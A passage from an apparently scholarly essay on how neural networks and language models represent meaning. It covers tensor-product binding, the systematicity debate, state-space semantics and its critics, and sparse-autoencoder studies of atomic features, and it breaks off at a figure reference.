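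A whole sentence can also be a filler. Aydede's *Language of Thought* gives the example of binding the pattern for "John loves Mary" to the role of first half of a conjunction. This solves Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem of "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", because each clause has its own role. But every level of nesting multiplies the length of the pattern. Activation vectors in the gpt-oss models have 2,880 numbers, which is only enough room for the full product of two vectors of about 53 numbers each. A language model that binds this way would have to use short vectors or compress the result.

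The pattern for John now depends on his role. When he is the beloved, his pattern is (−0.8, 0.6, −1.6, 1.2), and its dot product with the pattern for John as lover is zero. A probe for John as lover would give 5 for "John loves Mary" and 0 for "Mary loves John". It would miss John in the second sentence, even though the beloved vector can be used to recover his filler vector exactly. This context dependence is much more orderly than in the coffee example, because John's filler vector never changes and a fixed rule determines how each role transforms it. The scheme has one vehicle for John if we count filler vectors, but several if we count the patterns in the network.

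### Whether the parts are really there

In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the network doesn't contain the constituents of its representations. In their sense, a constituent has to occur whenever the whole does. But a network in the state (−1, 2, 2, 1) need not contain John's vector, (1, 2), anywhere, and a vector that doesn't occur can't cause anything. In a passage that Aydede quotes, they wrote that it would be "a miracle" if the network's behaviour nonetheless depended on such constituents.

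They also pointed out that a vector has no unique decomposition. For instance, (−1, 2, 2, 1) is also the sum of (−1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 1). Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that a symbolic machine faces the same problem. A machine could cut the string "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". It divides the string at the spaces because someone built it to do so, and a network can likewise be built to divide vectors in one way. This seems right, and it means that researchers have to look at how the network uses a vector to tell what its parts are.

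The claim that John's vector is absent also depends on the choice of axes. If lover is (1, 0) and beloved is (0, 1), the pattern for "John loves Mary" is (1, 2, 2, −1). John's two numbers are in the first and third units and Mary's are in the second and fourth, so both vectors are present by Fodor and McLaughlin's definition. Rotating the role vectors by about 53 degrees turns the pattern into (−1, 2, 2, 1). This need not change the network's behaviour, by the earlier argument, so it would be strange if John's vector had effects before the rotation and none after.

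Fodor and McLaughlin could respond by allowing a constituent of a representation to lie along a direction instead of in particular units. Tensor products would then have constituents, and Smolensky's network would contain a language of thought. Aydede reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the language of thought hypothesis requires structured representations and processes sensitive to that structure, however a machine realises them. A network that met both requirements, but whose representations did not contain their constituents, would have a new kind of language of thought. Aydede leaves open whether any such network exists.

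van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, accepts that the parts are absent and denies that they have to be present. He calls written English concatenative, because a complex expression in it physically contains its parts. A code like the earlier one, where 21 stood for brown dog, is merely functional: a reliable process can recover the parts, but they aren't there. His own example, Gödel numbering from logic, also records the order of the parts. Let 3 stand for "not" and 5 for the sentence P. Then "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵, or 1944, whereas the reverse order would be 2⁵ × 3³, or 864. van Gelder's slogan is that "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

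*Connectionist Languages of Thought* treats such codes as abbreviations, which may save memory. But to draw a conclusion from "there is sugar in the cup", the system must be able to apply a general rule about finding things in containers, and for that it has to expand the abbreviation into parts. The expanded version is an ordinary symbol structure. A network could instead link each abbreviation directly to its consequences, but it would have to learn a separate link for every case. This argument depends on the assumption that a network can't apply a general rule to an abbreviation without expanding it, and David Chalmers ran an experiment to show that it can.

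### Chalmers's argument and experiment

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, begins with a logical objection to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They discuss mainly networks with one unit per concept and say briefly that spreading each concept over several units changes nothing. Chalmers argues that if this were true, no neural network could represent structured thoughts. But Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that engineers can build a symbol-processing machine out of a network and that such a machine can represent structured thoughts, and nothing in their argument exempts these networks. Chalmers compares the argument to a proof that life could not have arisen on any planet, whose author, when reminded of the Earth, says she meant any other planet.

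Some readers take Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument to be about any system without constituents, whatever it is made of, which would exempt networks that have constituents. Chalmers replies that, on this reading, the argument assumes what Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to prove. His objection shows that we can't infer what distributed networks can do from networks with one unit per concept, but it doesn't show that a distributed network can work without constituents.

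Chalmers thinks the mistake is to assume that each concept is tied to its own units. Distributed representations can move, and he thinks it essential that no fixed pattern stands for the same concept, and only that concept, in every context, which directly denies one-to-one meaning. But his comparison with symbol machines doesn't support that strong a claim. A symbol on a machine's tape can move from square to square and keep the same shape. Structured thoughts require that a concept's representation can occur in different places or roles, and it can do so while keeping the same form.

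In the experiment, a network operated on whole sentences in a distributed code. Chalmers used 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive versions, such as "Michael is loved by John", with five options each for the subject, verb and object. He encoded them with a recursive auto-associative memory, a type of network designed by Jordan Pollack. It compresses three inputs of 13 numbers each into 13 numbers and learns to rebuild the inputs from these. A phrase inside a sentence is compressed first, and its code becomes one of the three inputs for the whole sentence. After training, the auto-associative memory could decode all 250 sentences correctly.

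Chalmers then trained a second network on 75 sentence pairs to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 numbers for its passive version. When he tested it on the 50 remaining active sentences, every output decoded to the correct passive sentence. It also got every new sentence right when going from passive to active. A network that had only memorised the 75 pairs would have done no better than chance.

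The system never unpacked a sentence into words before transforming it, which is evidence against the claim that a network must expand an abbreviation before it can apply a general rule. But the test was easy in some ways. The encoder had trained on all 250 sentences, including the ones in the test, so only the transformation was new. All the sentences had the same simple form, and the second network trained on 60 percent of them. Chalmers acknowledges that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive, and he offers the network only as proof that such processing is possible.

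The result also does not show that the code lacked constant vehicles. Four dimensions are enough to keep five options equally far apart, so twelve dimensions can hold separate codes for the subject, verb and object, and a thirteenth can mark active or passive. The encoder could therefore have given each word a fixed direction for each role, and the second network could have used these directions without a separate unpacking step. Chalmers's test measured whether the output was right, and it would have been right with or without constant vehicles.

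Fodor and McLaughlin also replied that connectionists have to explain why minds *must* be systematic, not just show how a network could be. They argued that one could equally well wire a network that can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Chalmers answers that one could also rewire a brain so that it was no longer systematic. The relevant question is whether normal development reliably produces a systematic system, and connectionists had no account of that in 1993. Guarini adds that "connectionist" covers too many designs to explain anything by itself, whereas a tensor product network that has the vectors for John, Mary, loving and the roles can represent every combination of them. The symbolic view is in much the same position, since it also needs general rules for combining its symbols.

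These replies did not end the dispute. *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major defender of the symbolic view was known to have conceded in print by 1994, and Fodor was still arguing in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) that Smolensky's solution failed.

### Binding in transformers

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses attention, a mechanism that none of these early networks had. Attention adds up the tokens' values, each weighted by how well its key matches a query. If each weight is just the dot product of query and key, this is the same calculation as recovering a filler from a tensor product, with keys as roles and values as fillers. For example, John's token might have the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 2), and Mary's the key (−0.8, 0.6) and the value (2, −1). A query of (0.6, 0.8) then has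 a dot product of 1 with John's key and 0 with Mary's, so attention returns John's value, (1, 2), as before.

Real transformers make the weights positive with an exponential function, then scale them to add up to 1. Ignoring a further constant that models apply, the weights in the example become 0.73 for John and 0.27 for Mary, which gives a blend of the two, about (1.27, 1.19). If the query vector is ten times as long, John's weight rises above 0.9999 and the result is almost exactly John. The same mechanism can therefore retrieve one filler nearly as exactly as a symbolic machine would, or mix several.

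In the summary of a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière bases a general hypothesis on this kind of mechanism. He proposes that attention lets language models combine distributed representations through "fuzzy variable binding" instead of stringing together discrete symbols. He thinks this explains much of their success and shows that networks can learn from data to behave systematically without a classical architecture. In the dispute about mechanism, the hypothesis supports Smolensky and van Gelder over Fodor and McLaughlin. Aydede could accept all of it and still call the result a language of thought, provided that the processing was sensitive to structure throughout. The design of attention shows only that such binding is possible, so experiments on a trained model are needed to find out whether that model uses it to keep track of who loves whom.

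Transformers are also closer than Smolensky's networks were to a symbolic representation, in which each part of a sentence has its own place. The words "John" and "Mary" each have their own activation vectors at their own positions in the text, so the model doesn't have to add them together to represent the sentence. The problem of superimposed parts returns when the model answers a question about the sentence, because it computes each prediction from a single activation vector, which must contain everything the answer depends on.

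Meanings can stay fixed even when binding is fuzzy, since attention could blend several values that are each the same in every text. They can also vary when binding is exact, if the one value attention selects differs from text to text. In the first layer, the value for "John" is computed from a vector that contains no information from the surrounding words. In later layers, it is computed from an activation vector that attention has already mixed with information from other tokens, so the filler may have changed before the model binds it to a role.

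## The relational view: meaning as position among other meanings

Rotating a network's axes changes the numbers in its vectors but leaves the distances between the vectors unchanged. Some philosophers think meaning depends on those distances. On their view, a model's vector for "cat" means what it does because it lies close to the vector for "dog", a little further from "cow" and a long way from "tax". This is a form of meaning holism, the view that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to many others, which is the opposite of Fodor's atomism.

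### Churchland's state spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a theory of this kind in the 1980s, for brains as well as artificial networks. In his state-space semantics, a concept is a point in the space of a network's possible activation vectors, and the closer two points are, the more similar the concepts are in meaning.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes one of Churchland's main examples, a network for recognising faces. It took in photographs of 64 × 64 pixels and had 256 hidden units between the input and the output. It trained on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs without faces. It then identified the right person in 98 percent of new photographs of the same people, and got the sex of strangers right about 80 percent of the time. In the space of the hidden units, faces lay in one region and other scenes in another, and men's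 and women's faces lay in different parts of the face region. Churchland treated the average point of each group as its prototype, so a face far from the prototype is unusual.

At first, Churchland held that a point gets its meaning from its coordinates. In a simplified face space, one axis might stand for nose width and another for the distance between the eyes. Two people would then have similar concepts if the corresponding points had similar positions on the same axes.

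### Why similarity may not be enough

No two brains are likely to put a concept at exactly the same point, so Churchland has to use similarity of meaning where philosophers usually use sameness of meaning. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore, the theory's most persistent critics, argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that similarity could not do any of the main jobs of a theory of meaning, even if we knew how to measure it.

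One job of a theory of meaning is to specify when sentences are true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, so a theory that gave "dead" a whole range of similar properties would make the sentence true before Nixon died. Replacing truth with rough truth doesn't help, because "dogs are cats" is false even though dogs are much like cats.

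A theory of meaning should also explain how words combine. "Brown" has to contribute the same meaning to "brown dog" and "brown cat", and Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity doesn't carry over in the way this requires. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" because cats and leopards are both felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous. But "cat" isn't similar to any part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage". The example shows that two things can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other, especially when they resemble it in different ways. It doesn't really involve composition, though, since "leopard" isn't part of the sentence about the explosion.

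A language has infinitely many sentences, so a translator needs a finite dictionary and rules for combining its entries. Fodor and Lepore doubt that such rules would preserve similarity of meaning. If the dictionary translated "dead" with a word for comatose, the entry would be nearly right, but many of the translated sentences would be false.

The last job is to explain what people do. Someone who wants a diamond and thinks that a certain shop sells diamonds will, other things being equal, go there. The explanation fails if the shop sells imitation diamonds, however similar they are to real ones. A landscape with a hungry tiger may also look much like one without, and Fodor and Lepore point out that telling such cases apart is a large part of what minds are for. Two similar things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal.

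These objections are strongest against a theory that treats a word's meaning as a vague range. Churchland could say instead that each word has an exact position in one person's space. "Dead" and "comatose" would then have different positions, and "brown" could have the same position every time that person uses it. Similarity would matter only in comparisons between people or between models. This reply answers the objection about composition and part of the one about action, but not the one about truth, because the distance between "dead" and "comatose" doesn't determine which of them applies to Nixon.

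### The problem of the axes

Whether two points are close depends on the axes. If one axis stood for a person's weight instead of nose width, people who look alike could end up far apart. Fodor and Lepore ask what makes one choice of axes right. Typical apples are red, so we could place apples in a space of colours, but we could equally place red in a space of fruits. The axes also need meanings of their own, which can't come from positions in the same space. If a causal connection with red things makes one axis stand for redness, a causal connection with dogs could presumably make a concept stand for dogs without any space.

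Comparing concepts between people raises another difficulty. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and a friend has never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has an axis for closeness to Guadalajara that your friend's lacks. The theory doesn't define a distance between a point in your space and a point in your friend's, so it provides no measure of how similar your concepts of Nebraska are. Similarity of meaning seems to require that the axes of both spaces have the same meanings, but Churchland hoped to do without sameness of meaning.

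Churchland answered in 1998 by no longer defining meaning in terms of the axes. *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Calvo Garzón, 1999) quotes a passage in which he says that a point gets its meaning from its position relative to all the other meaningful points, together with its causal relations to stable features of the environment. He still needed a way to compare relative positions in spaces with different axes, and took one from an experiment by the philosopher Aarre Laakso and the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell.

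### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, give two networks the same inputs and record the activation vectors of their hidden units. They compute the distance between every pair of vectors within each network, then correlate the two lists of distances. The correlation is 1 if the lists rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

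The following invented networks have different numbers of units, and no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 4) |
| Dog | (4, 1) | (2, 2, 6) |
| Car | (1, 7) | (5, 2, 0) |
| Distance from cat to dog | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from cat to car | 6 | 6 |
| Distance from dog to car | 6.7 | 6.7 |

In network B, for example, cat and dog differ by 1, 2 and 2. The squares of these numbers add up to 9, so the distance is 3. The two lists of distances are identical, so their correlation is 1. Rotating, reflecting or shifting either network's vectors would not change the distances. Doubling every number in network B would double its distances, but the correlation would still be 1.

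Correlation is also unaffected by adding a constant to every distance, which is harder to justify. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with distances of 101, 102 and 103, even though the pairs in the second case are all almost equally far apart.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four codings, which they liken to the senses of different species. Three codings gave measurements of the light from each sample, either as decimals, in binary, or with each measurement spread over five units. The fourth, sequential coding gave only the sample's number in the list, although the list was in order of colour. They trained five networks on each coding, and every network had three hidden units.

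The correlations between networks with the same coding were all above 0.87. Between networks with different codings of the light, they were above 0.8, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential coding. Some of this agreement was already in the inputs, since the decimal and five-unit inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other. The task also produces some of it, because any network that has learned the colours will tend to put two reds closer together than a red and a blue.

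In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell used only decimal and sequential codings and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn. For the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each coding. These networks hadn't just copied their inputs, since hidden distances and input distances had an average correlation of only 0.23 for the decimal coding and 0.33 for the sequential one. But the correlation between decimal and sequential networks was only about 0.3, though both had learned the same five colours. Laakso and Cottrell think this is probably because they trained these networks for less time. The result is still a problem for their view, because this comparison is the closest to comparing two species with different senses.

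Townsend later applied an extended version of the method to a wider range of networks. Networks that categorised colours developed consistent arrangements, which matched people's judgements about colour. Networks that recognised faces could arrange the same people differently and still identify them correctly. If relative position determines meaning, two such networks have different concepts of the same person, even if their identifications always match.

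### Are these distances between meanings?

Fodor and Lepore reply that Laakso and Cottrell compared the wrong kind of space. Each axis of an activation space corresponds to a neuron, or to a unit in an artificial network, while each axis of a semantic space corresponds to a property such as hardness. A method for matching brain states might therefore not match their meanings.

In Fodor and Lepore's example, your space has three axes, for hardness, colour and weight. A friend's space has the same three and a fourth for how animate things are, and your friend thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The two of you agree about rocks on the three shared axes, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that your concepts of a rock are similar. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that two people's concepts match if one person's space fits inside the other's. It's less effective against the distance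 method, which uses all the axes. Rocks would be further from bricks and closer to animals in your friend's space than in yours, so the correlation between the two sets of distances would fall. Fodor and Lepore's more general point stands, because Laakso and Cottrell assume that distances between activation vectors are distances between meanings.

A perfect match between distances would also not determine what the points refer to. Calvo Garzón adapts a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a foreign word could refer either to rabbits or to attached parts of rabbits, and nothing the speakers do settles which. He imagines one network that learns English sentences about white rabbits and white cats, and another that learns sentences about white things that each make up 99 percent of a rabbit or a cat. "White" is related to the two animal terms in the same way in both networks, so he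 expects their internal distances to match. The distances would then give no reason to translate the foreign word as "rabbit" rather than "99 percent of a rabbit".

### What each of us happens to know

Much of what a person knows about dogs has no bearing on what "dog" means. You may know that your neighbour's dog hates postmen, and someone else may know how to breed poodles. Philosophers call such knowledge collateral information. If every relation between concepts helps determine their meaning, these differences in what people know will give the concept of a dog a different relative position in each person's space.

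Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Laakso and Cottrell's method can't deal with this. Their networks received different codings of the same colour samples, so none of them had learned from different experiences. Calvo Garzón contrasts a dog breeder with someone who has met few dogs but has learned to recognise them just as well. His network example is the task of adding two numbers between 0 and 0.5. If the inputs have one decimal place, there are 36 possible pairs. One network can learn to add from five examples that cover the whole range, such as 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.5 + 0.5. Another might learn from fourteen examples, twelve of which have sums between 0.2 and 0.4. He predicts a low correlation between networks with such different histories, even if both learn to add correctly, but he doesn't test this.

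Two networks can always add two numbers correctly and still have different distances between their internal vectors. One network could keep the two numbers in separate hidden units and add them at the output, so its hidden vectors for 0.1 + 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.1 would be about 0.42 apart. Another could add the numbers in its hidden layer, which would make the two vectors identical. This example doesn't show that different experience usually produces different internal distances.

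Churchland could try to count only the relations that belong to a word's meaning, such as the one between "dog" and "animal", and ignore those that reflect facts about particular dogs. But this requires the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which he rejects, as many philosophers have since Quine. He could instead allow only axes for what we can sense, so that people with similar senses would have similar concepts. Fodor and Lepore find this deeply implausible, and Churchland rejects it too. Fodor's own symbols face a similar problem if we identify them by their causal roles.

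### A network of words

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, defend a current version of the relational view for language models. They start from the observation that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same other words. In their illustration, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing", so its vector is (50, 77, 3). The vector for "cat" is (48, 4, 2) and the vector for "bird" is (0, 10, 47). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In this example, the cosine similarity is 0.61 for dog and cat, 0.21 for dog and bird, and 0.06 for cat and bird.

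The axes in this example are counts, not properties such as hardness, so nobody has to decide which meanings are basic. The axes of a neural network's vectors usually lack even that clear an interpretation. Grindrod and colleagues treat the space as a convenient picture of a network in which words are nodes joined by links of varying strength. Many spaces can represent the same network, some better than others, so researchers can compare a word's nearest neighbours in two models instead of its coordinates.

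Holism still seems to make meaning unstable. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to every other word, learning one new word would change the meaning of all the others. Two speakers with slightly different vocabularies would then never mean the same thing, and it would be unclear how they understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues reply that only changes in relative position matter for communication. For example, if we doubled the text and the new half was like the old, every count would double but every cosine would stay the same.

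New text usually changes the cosines as well, so they measured how much. They built vectors from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words) by counting which words occur within ten words of each other, then added an Ernest Hemingway short story of just under 1,500 words and rebuilt the vectors. "Glass" occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, which is set in a café. Its nearest neighbours changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". "Know" occurs 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story. All its similarities changed slightly (with "understand", for example, from 0.95231 to 0.95284), but its nine nearest neighbours and their order stayed the same.

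Grindrod and colleagues repeated the comparison using Word2vec, a small neural network that learns one vector per word. They trained one version on about 143 million words of Wikipedia and the other on the same text plus 21 million words from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Word | Added text | Nearest neighbours that stayed on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | Hemingway's story | 0 of 9 |
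| Know | Hemingway's story | 9 of 9 |
| Atomism | Philosophy encyclopedia | 7 of 10 |
| Can | Philosophy encyclopedia | 10 of 10 |

"Atomism" occurs only nine times in the Wikipedia sample but 662 times in the encyclopedia. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so its results differ from run to run even on the same text. We would need to know how much the neighbours of "atomism" change between runs before attributing all three replacements to the encyclopedia.

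These results are good evidence against the claim that any change in a language changes everything in it. Common words act as anchors, and the more text a model learns from, the less a small addition moves them. The results also address part of Calvo Garzón's worry, because the models in each pair learned from different text and still gave "know" and "can" similar positions. But one model in each pair had learned from all of the other's text and some more, while two people, or two models from different companies, may have much less experience in common.

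The comparison also assumes that we know which neighbours are the same. Grindrod and colleagues match them by spelling, as Laakso and Cottrell match vectors by the input that produced them. If "saucer" is close to "glass" in two models but means something different in each, we learn little about "glass" from the match. Checking "saucer" by its own neighbours raises the same problem for those neighbours. Spelling is a reasonable guide for two models of English, but it doesn't help us match words between English and Chinese, or match unnamed directions inside a model.

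### How much change makes a new meaning?

"Atomism" kept seven of its ten neighbours, but the relational view doesn't determine whether that is enough to preserve its meaning. Grindrod and colleagues offer two replies to critics who want a threshold. The first is that communication may succeed by degrees. Suppose you tell a friend that you like peas, and your friend serves marrowfat peas, which you don't like. You and your friend have always understood "peas" slightly differently, but you only call this a failure of communication when the difference matters. The second is that there may be a threshold, which researchers would find by observing when people complain of misunderstanding each other, rather than by studying the space.

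Both replies are reasonable for communication, but neither is enough for the one-to-one view, which requires that if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Overlap between neighbours doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a word counts as having the same meaning in two models if it shares at least seven of its ten nearest neighbours. The word could share seven neighbours between the first and second models, and seven between the second and third, but only four between the first and third. It would then have the same meaning in the first and second models, and in the second and third, but not in the first and third. Any threshold short of complete overlap has this problem, and complete overlap is too strict because it would count many trivial differences as changes of meaning.

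Closeness also leaves out distinctions that matter for truth. In the Wikipedia model, "can" and "must" have a similarity of 0.89, but "you can leave" and "you must leave" mean different things. Fodor and Lepore's objection about "dead" and "comatose" therefore applies to real vectors. A defender could correctly reply that the two words still have different positions and that a model can use the difference. But this reply makes the small differences between neighbours as important as what they have in common, and a list of nearest neighbours doesn't record those differences.

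Sharp boundaries are possible in a continuous space if the vectors fall into clusters with little between them. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) revises Churchland's theory along these lines for simple networks. He treats a cluster of activation vectors as a single vehicle, so every vector in it has the same content even though their numbers differ. This removes the problem of the three models within any one network, because a vector is either in the cluster or not. It also makes the relational view look more like the symbolic one, with clusters as the symbols.

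Whether this works for a language model depends on how its vectors are distributed. A network trained to sort colours into five categories can be expected to form five clusters, but predicting text has no fixed number of categories. Grindrod and Grindrod's algorithm sorted RoBERTa's embeddings into 200 clusters, and with 100 or 400 clusters the boundaries would have been elsewhere. Shea also says that his theory doesn't extend to conceptual thought, so we can't assume it covers the meanings of words.

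The distances between a trained model's token embeddings are the same in every text. Activation vectors vary with the text, so "bank" has a different set of neighbours each time it occurs. Grindrod thinks the relational view also applies to activation vectors, and that each occurrence of a word has its own place in the network of similarities. He acknowledges that the vectors also contain information about the rest of the text and about the world, which complicates the idea that closeness between them is similarity of meaning. Two vectors might be close because the words mean similar things, or because both words come from legal documents. He rejects building word meanings out of the latents that sparse autoencoders find, though such latents would offer a way to separate the two kinds of closeness.

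## The view that models contain a fixed stock of elementary features

Many AI researchers hope to find a one-to-one code beneath the distributed one. On this view, each activation vector is a sum of directions, each direction stands for one feature, and the same directions recur from text to text. A model would then have something like Fodor's stock of symbols, but would add them together instead of placing them side by side. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention one practical reason for this hope, which is that a complete list of a model's features might let researchers check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie.

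### Vectors as sums of features

The claim that models represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is a text, and f(x) is the vector of d numbers that the model computes for it. A is a matrix with M columns, each of which is the direction for one feature and has length 1. The list z(x) contains M nonnegative strengths, one per feature. Multiplying A by z(x) scales each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results. M is much larger than d, but at most K strengths are above zero for any one text. For a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon, the active features might include tennis, each of the two players, England and one-sided victories.

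The earlier example of cat, tax and violin has this form, with d = 2 and M = 3. If cat is active at strength 1 and tax at 0.2, the vector is 1 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.9, 0.17). Dot products and a threshold missed the tax feature. But if at most two features are active and no strength is negative, cat at 1 and tax at 0.2 is the only combination that gives this vector. A search for a short description can therefore recover features that dot products miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how many dimensions each approach needs. For a single linear map to read back every combination of active features, the number of dimensions has to grow almost with the square of the number of active features, whereas for a search it only has to grow roughly in proportion.

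Peng and colleagues assume that different descriptions never give the same vector. They require that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and the bars stand for length. If two different lists of K strengths gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries and A would turn it into zero, which the condition forbids. The directions for cat, tax and violin meet the condition for K = 1 but not for K = 2, because equal amounts of all three cancel out.

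### Training a sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows A or z for a real model, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero. This gives a strength for each latent. The second half, the decoder, scales each latent's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the vector. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual training objective. If Â contains the latents' directions and ẑ(x) their strengths, it is to minimise

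‖f(x) − Âẑ(x)‖² + λS(ẑ(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one (leaving out a constant the decoder adds). S is a penalty for using many latents, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input. For vectors of 2,880 numbers, it could use 5,760 latents, one for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half. It would rebuild every vector perfectly with up to 2,880 latents active, and we would learn nothing. The penalty discourages this solution. Raising λ reduces the number of active latents but makes the rebuilt vectors less accurate. Some newer designs replace the penalty by keeping only the k largest strengths for each vector.

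Training therefore favours short descriptions, whether or not the latents mean anything. Researchers label the latents afterwards, usually by looking at the texts in which each is most active. Many of the labels make good sense, but this is weaker evidence of meaning than it seems. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though the latents' directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

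### Why there might be only one right dictionary

Peng and colleagues call the features in their postulate atomic, because they can prove that no rival dictionary does as well. Suppose another dictionary has m directions, B, and strengths, u(x), of which at most k are above zero. Suppose also that it is exact, so that f(x) = Bu(x) for every text. If the original features occur in enough combinations, B and u must be the same as A and z, apart from their order, whenever

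- m = M and k = K, or
- k < K, or
- m < M and k < 2K.

A dictionary identical to the original can't have a smaller k or m, so the second and third cases never arise. Therefore, no exact dictionary has shorter descriptions than the atomic one, and any exact dictionary with fewer directions must use at least twice as many of them for some text. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries whose descriptions are at least as long.

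The condition about combinations is strong because it requires every set of K features to occur together, with strengths that vary independently. To see why the strengths matter, suppose blue is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1). If every blue square gives the vector (1, 1), a single "blue square" direction can replace the two features. It can't if some texts give (2, 1) and others (1, 2), because these vectors point in different directions.

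Real features often imply or exclude each other. Any text that mentions a woman called Lily also mentions a woman, so the feature for Lily never occurs without the feature for women. The theorem does not apply directly to such features, and Peng and colleagues treat them separately.

### What a small dictionary recovers

A trained dictionary probably has fewer latents than the model has features. Peng and colleagues prove that it can still recover the most common ones, which they call the recovery principle. Number the features from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active in a text. Let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all the features after the first m. A well-trained dictionary of size m then recovers every feature for which

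pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. A larger dictionary has a smaller T(m), so it recovers more features and keeps the ones that smaller dictionaries found. The proof assumes that the dictionary may use as many latents per text as there are active features, and that its error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and has a very small vocabulary. The word "sidewalktree" would let this person describe the scene in one word instead of two. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree", so there is pressure to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

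The guarantee is weak. If pᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers about √m features when C is 1, or 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. If pᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, and there are ten times as many features as latents, the guarantee covers none with the same C. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations. The case for the theory therefore depends mainly on its tests.

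### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, each of which turns a whole text into one vector. They used 90 million texts to train dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

If the recovery principle holds, many directions in a small dictionary should also occur in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired latents from different dictionaries and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6 percent of directions for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared latents by the texts in which they were active, the figures were 59.7 percent for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron.

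These matches can't be due to chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never have a similarity above 0.1. But a similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so matching directions are similar rather than the same. Two directions that each match a third can even be perpendicular. Nearest neighbours have the same problem with thresholds.

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections, including one made up entirely of datasets built from Wikipedia and one that excluded such datasets. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, at most 15 percent matched, and the median was 1 percent.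 Some of the collections shared texts, which may have raised the higher figures, but the overlap was the same for principal component analysis.

The third prediction is about broad features and the narrower ones that imply them. Earlier researchers had found that larger dictionaries often replace a broad latent with several narrow ones, which they called feature splitting. Peng and colleagues predict that the broad latent should return if the dictionary grows further. They looked for latents that identified the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. On average, the best latent for a category was most accurate in the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, for broad and narrow categories alike. The latent for words starting with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries shows the predicted dip and return:

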